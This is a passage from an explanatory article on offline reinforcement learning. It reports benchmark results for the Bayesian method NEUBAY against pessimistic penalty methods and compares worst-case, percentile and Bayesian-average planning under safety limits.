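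For larger problems, Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural network models on the data and treats them as a sample from the posterior. The agent practises in one model at a time and remembers the whole run, so it can learn which kind of environment it is in. NEUBAY does not penalise unfamiliar actions. It ends a simulated run only when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. These runs often last hundreds of steps, so NEUBAY relies less on its own estimates of later reward, which are often inflated.

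The researchers tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets from simulated robots. On the usual scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

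NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven data sets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality ones with little variety.

Comparisons between separate algorithms mix the effect of the penalty with many other differences, so a better test adds a penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties left the average score at about 80, while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between data sets, and on one with a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These results are evidence against using heavy penalties everywhere, but they don't show that penalties are useless.

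These benchmarks mainly vary who or what generated the data, not the number of samples, so they test the premise about scarce data only indirectly. The researchers also chose two settings for each data set by checking performance in the true environment, as is common for such benchmarks. An operator with only a small data set and no safe way to test policies couldn't do that.

#### Why a good average is not enough

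The case against pessimism is about average reward, and an agent with a high average can still be unsafe. Suppose a door-opening method is acceptable only if it succeeds at least 45% of the time, because each failure may damage the door. Under the uniform prior, the chance that B succeeds less often than that is about 6%, compared with less than 0.1% for A. An operator who accepts at most a 5% chance that a method is unacceptable has to reject B, although B is probably better and has the higher average.

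Learning by trial is also harder to justify when failures do harm. In the bandit with an unknown arm that pays with probability 0.1, the agent gives up only four payouts for a chance to gain 40. But on average, nine of its ten trials fail. If each failure were a fall down the stairs, the later reward wouldn't undo the harm.

The benchmark results also show that a method with a higher average can be less reliable. On one data set with a walking robot, NEUBAY scored 106.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 23.0 over its training runs. The best earlier method scored 95.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who can train several agents and test them safely might prefer NEUBAY, but someone who has to deploy the first one they train might not. None of these scores includes a separate limit on violations.

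A planner can use the worst case only for safety, to decide which policies respect the violation limit, and then choose the permitted policy with the highest posterior average reward. If neither door posed a risk, such a planner would choose B. It would still lose reward when the worst-case test excludes safe policies, but it wouldn't also plan for the worst-case reward.

The table compares worst-case planning with the alternatives. Its last column describes what usually happens with few samples, but the loss in a given environment can be much larger or smaller.

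| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Typical loss with few samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Enough data on all relevant transitions to build a set with known coverage | A certified value and, with a safety constraint, the violation limit, both with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Large if good policies use rarely tried actions or many uncertain steps; sometimes no policy passes |
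| Penalties | Good data along the best policy and a penalty that covers the estimation errors | A lower bound on return and a limit on the loss, but no violation limit | Small if the best policy is well represented in the data, otherwise large |
| Bayesian average | A prior that fits the environment | The best average over the posterior, with no promise for a single environment | Small on average if the prior is right, but with a risk of harm |
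| Percentile | A prior and a chosen $\delta$ | A return that the policy reaches with posterior probability $1-\delta$ | Usually between the average and the worst case |
| Soft-robust objectives | A distribution over models or a weight for the worst case | Usually none for a single environment | Depends on the distribution or weight |
| Online robust methods | A set size chosen in advance, plus new experience or a simulator | For robust sparse sampling, a nearly optimal worst case over the chosen set; for DQN-URBE, none | Depends mostly on the set size; exploration can reduce it but adds risk |
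| Adversarial training and domain randomisation | A simulator and a range of conditions | Usually none beyond the test results | Depends on the range, and stays until someone narrows it and retrains the agent |
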